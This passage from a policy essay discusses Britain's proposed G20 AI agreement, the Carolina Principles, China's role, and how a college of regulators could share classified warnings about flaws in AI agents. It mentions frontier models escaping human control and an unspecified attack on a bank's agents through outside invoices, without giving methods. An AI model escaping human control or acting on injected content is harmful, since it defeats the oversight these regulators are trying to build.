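Britain will hold the presidency of the G20 in 2027 and wants to use it to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four aims:

- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
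- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

AISI is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami this month, and Britain is offering its expertise to other countries. Quick incident reports would help a college of supervisors if they also reached the host countries. But the announcement is mainly about frontier models escaping human control, and it proposes no body to supervise agents in use. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain will seek this agreement before passing its own AI law. Britain will therefore be asking other governments for commitments it has not yet made binding at home.

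The G20 works by consensus, and its ministers set a different direction in September. The G20's *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026) calls on members to "preserve national sovereignty" in governing new technology, rely on existing sector rules where they can, and cooperate voluntarily. The Next Web's *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* points out that a country with most of the leading developers has less to gain from international oversight than countries with no leading developers. A voluntary college of existing regulators would fit the Carolina Principles much better than a new global body, so it may be the most that Britain can get the G20 to support.

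### China, secrets and the size of the group

Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that Britain's plan needs both the United States and China. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek report based on Politico's coverage, describes the plan as a "coalition of the willing" that must deal with American reservations and Chinese ambitions. China does not belong to the network of institutes and is building its own organisation. In July, twenty-nine countries, none of them Western, signed the agreement to establish it.

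China's absence from the college would matter less during an emergency than before one. Many Chinese developers let anyone download their models. If the Dublin platform ran one on its own computers, neither the developer nor the Chinese government could switch it off, and the Irish authorities could deal with the platform directly. Before an emergency, however, the developer might be the first to learn of a flaw. A limited agreement to exchange warnings about flaws in such models would therefore be worth having even without wider cooperation. Participants in the July dialogue said the two countries might work together on responses to incidents with downloadable models and on reports on systemic risk in finance.

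Secrecy also limits what allies can tell each other. The American executive order of June created a classified process for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models", so an American official might know that a model was dangerous but be forbidden to tell MAS why. Trager and colleagues add that governments could use an international monitoring body to gain access to the laboratories' technology.

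Canada's AI institute recommends that evaluators explain their aims and methods but withhold details that would help someone cause harm. A college could treat warnings the same way. The American member might tell MAS to stop the bank's agents from reading outside invoices until noon, without describing the attack. MAS could follow the instruction but could not judge whether it was justified. The home authority should therefore have to explain the warning fully to the other members once the flaw is fixed. Otherwise, it could use secret warnings to favour its own companies.

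These difficulties are the main argument for starting with a few trusted countries, which can agree faster and share more. At the G7 summit in June, Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for an American-led coalition, and Canada agreed, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*. Trager and colleagues think a small group may be necessary at first, and that other countries could then move towards a broader agreement because they would not want to be left out.

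Others doubt that the rest of the world would accept rules from such a group. In *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI*, Finlay (2026) and Costa Rica's technology minister call for a trust fund so that poorer countries can take part in negotiations. They also propose that a few countries of different kinds test AI rules together across borders, as financial regulators already do with new products. In the consultations before July's UN dialogue, governments put building their own capacity first, while most other groups put safety first.

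The Basel Committee's history supports both sides. It began with a small group of rich countries, and much of the world adopted its standards. But China, India and Brazil didn't get seats until 2009, about 34 years after the first Concordat.

A college can avoid that wait more easily than a world body can, because it deals with one platform and can admit countries based on how much they depend on it. Suppose the Dublin platform handled 30% of Kenya's mobile payments but earned only 1% of its revenue there. Kenya would have little influence over the company and no frontier developer of its own to give it leverage. Kenya should still have a seat, and a fund like the one Finlay proposes could pay for its experts to attend.
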